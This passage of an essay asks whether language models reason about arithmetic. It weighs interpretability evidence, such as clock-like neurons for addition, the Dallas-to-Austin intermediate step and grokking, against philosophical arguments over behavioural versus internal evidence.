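The mechanism works like a set of clocks with different numbers of hours. A ten-hour clock shows 14 as 4, and a two-hour clock shows only whether a number is odd or even. The model also has clocks with 5, 20, 50 and 100 hours. The largest can distinguish numbers up to 100, but its reading is blurred, so 14 looks much like 13 or 15, and the two-hour clock helps rule these out. When the researchers switched off just the two neurons that deal with odd and even numbers, the model became more likely to give answers that were off by one.

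Most of the addition in one layer was traced to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the total there. Switching these off lowered the model's accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer lowered it only to 86 per cent.

The researchers also copied the internal activity from a question about months into an ordinary sum. For a question about six months after August, they expected the model to output 14, not February. Across many such questions, it output the expected sum in just over 60 per cent of cases, including answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The same technique showed where some errors came from. The model often failed on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October, but in 63 per cent of the tests on such failures it had correctly reached the sum, in this case 30, and then failed to convert it into a month.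 An examiner who saw only the wrong month might have concluded that the model couldn't add.

These results are limited because Feucht and colleagues studied one small model and didn't work out how it converts sums into months. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the same work, says the account is incomplete because the researchers had to amplify the clock signals to many times their natural strength to change the answers.

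The "bag of heuristics" and the clocks may be partly the same mechanism. A neuron that favours even results looks like an isolated rule of thumb until someone finds the neurons for the other clocks, and then it looks like part of a method. This may not explain all of the difference between the studies' findings, since they used different models and ranges of numbers. But researchers still have to interpret a list of active neurons, and more than one rule can fit both the answers and the internal evidence.

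### Whether this is reasoning

On the behavioural account, how a model adds matters only for what it implies about the model's answers to other sums. A neuron that promotes results between 150 and 180 is little help in adding ten-digit numbers, so finding one is a reason to test large sums before concluding that the model can add in general.

On the process account, whether a system reasons depends on which processes count as reasoning. By the working definition, both Claude's parallel paths and Llama's clocks count as reasoning about small sums, because the steps depend on the numbers and carry over to new sums and to dates. Block held that the right process matters, but he allowed for intelligent Martians with unfamiliar mechanisms, so his view doesn't exclude these methods just because people add differently. The stored table of digit sums doesn't rule out reasoning either, because pupils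 have one too.

The stricter definition in *Measuring AI Reasoning* probably excludes these models, because they answer after passing the sum through a fixed series of layers instead of choosing each step as they go. If the same model wrote out a long addition digit by digit, the number of steps would depend on the sum, and the model would come closer to meeting the definition. Requiring a search makes more sense for hard proofs than for 36 + 59, which most adults answer without searching.

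On the graded account, a model can have some reasoning about sums and much less about other things, and internal evidence can help to fill in the profile. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose a scheme of this sort for understanding, which they take to be a grasp of how things are connected. They distinguish three levels:

- Conceptual understanding: the model has a single feature for different descriptions of the same thing.
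- Understanding of the state of the world: the model connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding: the model replaces many separate facts with a compact mechanism that connects them.

Their example for the first level is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in an earlier Claude model. The feature responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was involved. It also affected the model's output. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. A feature that was only correlated with mentions of the bridge would not have had this effect.

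The third level is closest to reasoning, and the evidence for it includes grokking. A small model may mostly memorise its training examples for a long time, then fairly suddenly start to answer new ones correctly. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time, which suggests that it has replaced stored examples with something more compact. Shieber had to infer compactness from answers and the size of the universe, but researchers can sometimes observe it developing inside a model.

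Beckmann and Queloz think language models use such mechanisms alongside the cruder ones, and one of Anthropic's examples fits this view. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activated features for Texas and then reached Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer became Sacramento, so the model was using the intermediate step. But they also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which would be enough to answer this question without inference. The model may therefore have both reasoned and recalled the answer.

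### Do examiners have to look inside?

Some philosophers think better behavioural tests can't settle whether a system reasons. In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, Millière argues that there are hard limits to what we can infer about intelligence from behaviour, and that researchers should try to uncover mechanisms instead of pursuing high scores. Konigsberg (2026) argues in *Beyond Behavior* that a benchmark score establishes that a system produces correct outputs, but researchers use it to support claims about what the system is. He thinks AI research inherited this problem from Turing. He wants researchers to keep the behavioural evidence but stop treating it as sufficient for such claims.

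Konigsberg compares this with the history of psychology. From about 1913 to the late 1950s, many academic psychologists accepted only observable behaviour as evidence and refused to discuss internal processes. He says psychology could explain much more once it dropped this restriction.

The comparison helps his case less than he suggests, because the psychologists who revived talk of internal processes mostly studied them through behaviour, such as errors and reaction times. Edward Tolman, whom Konigsberg mentions as a forerunner, argued in the 1940s that rats have maps in their heads. Part of his evidence was that rats whose usual path to food was blocked often chose a new path that led towards it. This resembles the detours that exposed the taxi models, and it didn't require examining the rats' brains. Psychology changed mainly in which questions researchers were willing to investigate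 through behaviour.

Konigsberg also says that no behavioural test can distinguish a system that reasons from one that uses a lookup table with identical outputs. This is true by definition, but Shieber showed that an examiner can rule out a complete table without looking inside the system. Konigsberg's argument is stronger when the alternative to reasoning is a compact procedure that gives the same answers throughout the range, because an examiner who wants to know which one the system uses then needs evidence other than its answers.

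Gilestro agrees that mechanisms matter, but worries that no evidence will satisfy some sceptics. He describes a "mimicry trap", in which people first assume that something can't be intelligent, then reclassify every sign of intelligence as imitation. To avoid the trap, he asks sceptics to specify what would change their minds. They must choose something researchers can test, commit to it before the evidence arrives, and accept the same evidence from a person or an animal. He thinks language models' behaviour, together with what researchers have found inside them, already makes crude claims of "mere mimicry" hard to defend.

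An objection to a mechanism can still be sound, as Gilestro accepts. For example, the claim that the Dallas answer was recall is testable, and the swap to California is the right kind of test.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal evidence can't stand on its own, though they are mainly concerned with whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Researchers often look for beliefs with a probe, a small program trained to predict something from a model's internal activity. They might train one on sentences labelled true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", and conclude from its success that the model represents truth. But most true sentences in such a set are also widely believed by experts, so the probe might have found a representation of what experts believe instead. One early probe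 worked on affirmative sentences but failed on sentences containing "not".

Even a perfect probe might not distinguish believing a claim from merely acting as if it were true, as a lawyer may do with a client's story. We tell these apart in a person by changing the circumstances and the stakes and seeing whether she still relies on the claim. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to study models' behaviour across many contexts, using internal methods as part of that work.

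An experiment on a model's internals is also a finite test of reasoning. The evidence for Llama's clocks, for example, is that changing certain neurons changed the answers as expected on the questions the researchers tried. Such an experiment can be much more informative than other tests, because changing an intermediate step distinguishes explanations that predict the same answer to every ordinary question. But someone who finds a mechanism for two-digit sums still has to check whether the model uses it for word problems.

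Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, so its failure to find a cosine calculation is weaker evidence than its success in finding the path through Texas. Anthropic also says that the tools may introduce patterns that aren't in the model. In 2025, researchers needed a few hours to understand what the method showed for a prompt of a few dozen words.

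### Why we trust other people

We credit other people with reasoning without inspecting their brains. If behaviour is enough evidence for people, it seems unfair to ask for more from a machine. Turing made a similar point in 1950 in reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that a machine would not equal a brain unless it wrote sonnets because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, on that view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person.

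Konigsberg answers that we never rely on behaviour alone with people. We also know that they have a nervous system like ours, grew up as we did and share our evolutionary history. In his example of someone reporting pain, the person's words are only part of the evidence, and we have none of the rest for a machine.

This is a good reply to the claim that the two cases are the same, but it doesn't make behaviour worthless as evidence about machines. People credited each other with reasoning long before anyone knew what neurons did, and they also credit animals that are built very differently from us. Gilestro, who studies insects, describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a reward. The bees then rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen moved. This flexibility is evidence that they weren't just copying, even though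 a bee has only about a million neurons and its last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago.

Shared biology seems to matter mainly because it limits the other possible explanations for correct answers. A teacher can trust a short exam because pupils make a fairly small number of familiar mistakes, and none of them has memorised every exam paper ever published. A language model might have, and internal evidence can help rule out such explanations where shared biology can't.

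Suppose a set of right answers is a hundred times more likely from a system that reasons about a topic than from one that doesn't. If the odds that a pupil reasons about it start at 9 to 1, the answers raise them to 900 to 1, and few teachers would want more evidence. If the odds for an unfamiliar machine start at 1 to 99, the same answers raise them only to about even. If researchers then find an internal mechanism that is twenty times more likely in a machine that reasons, even given those answers, the odds rise to about 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent. But nobody yet has a good way to justify a figure like twenty, because the available methods miss most of what the machine computes.
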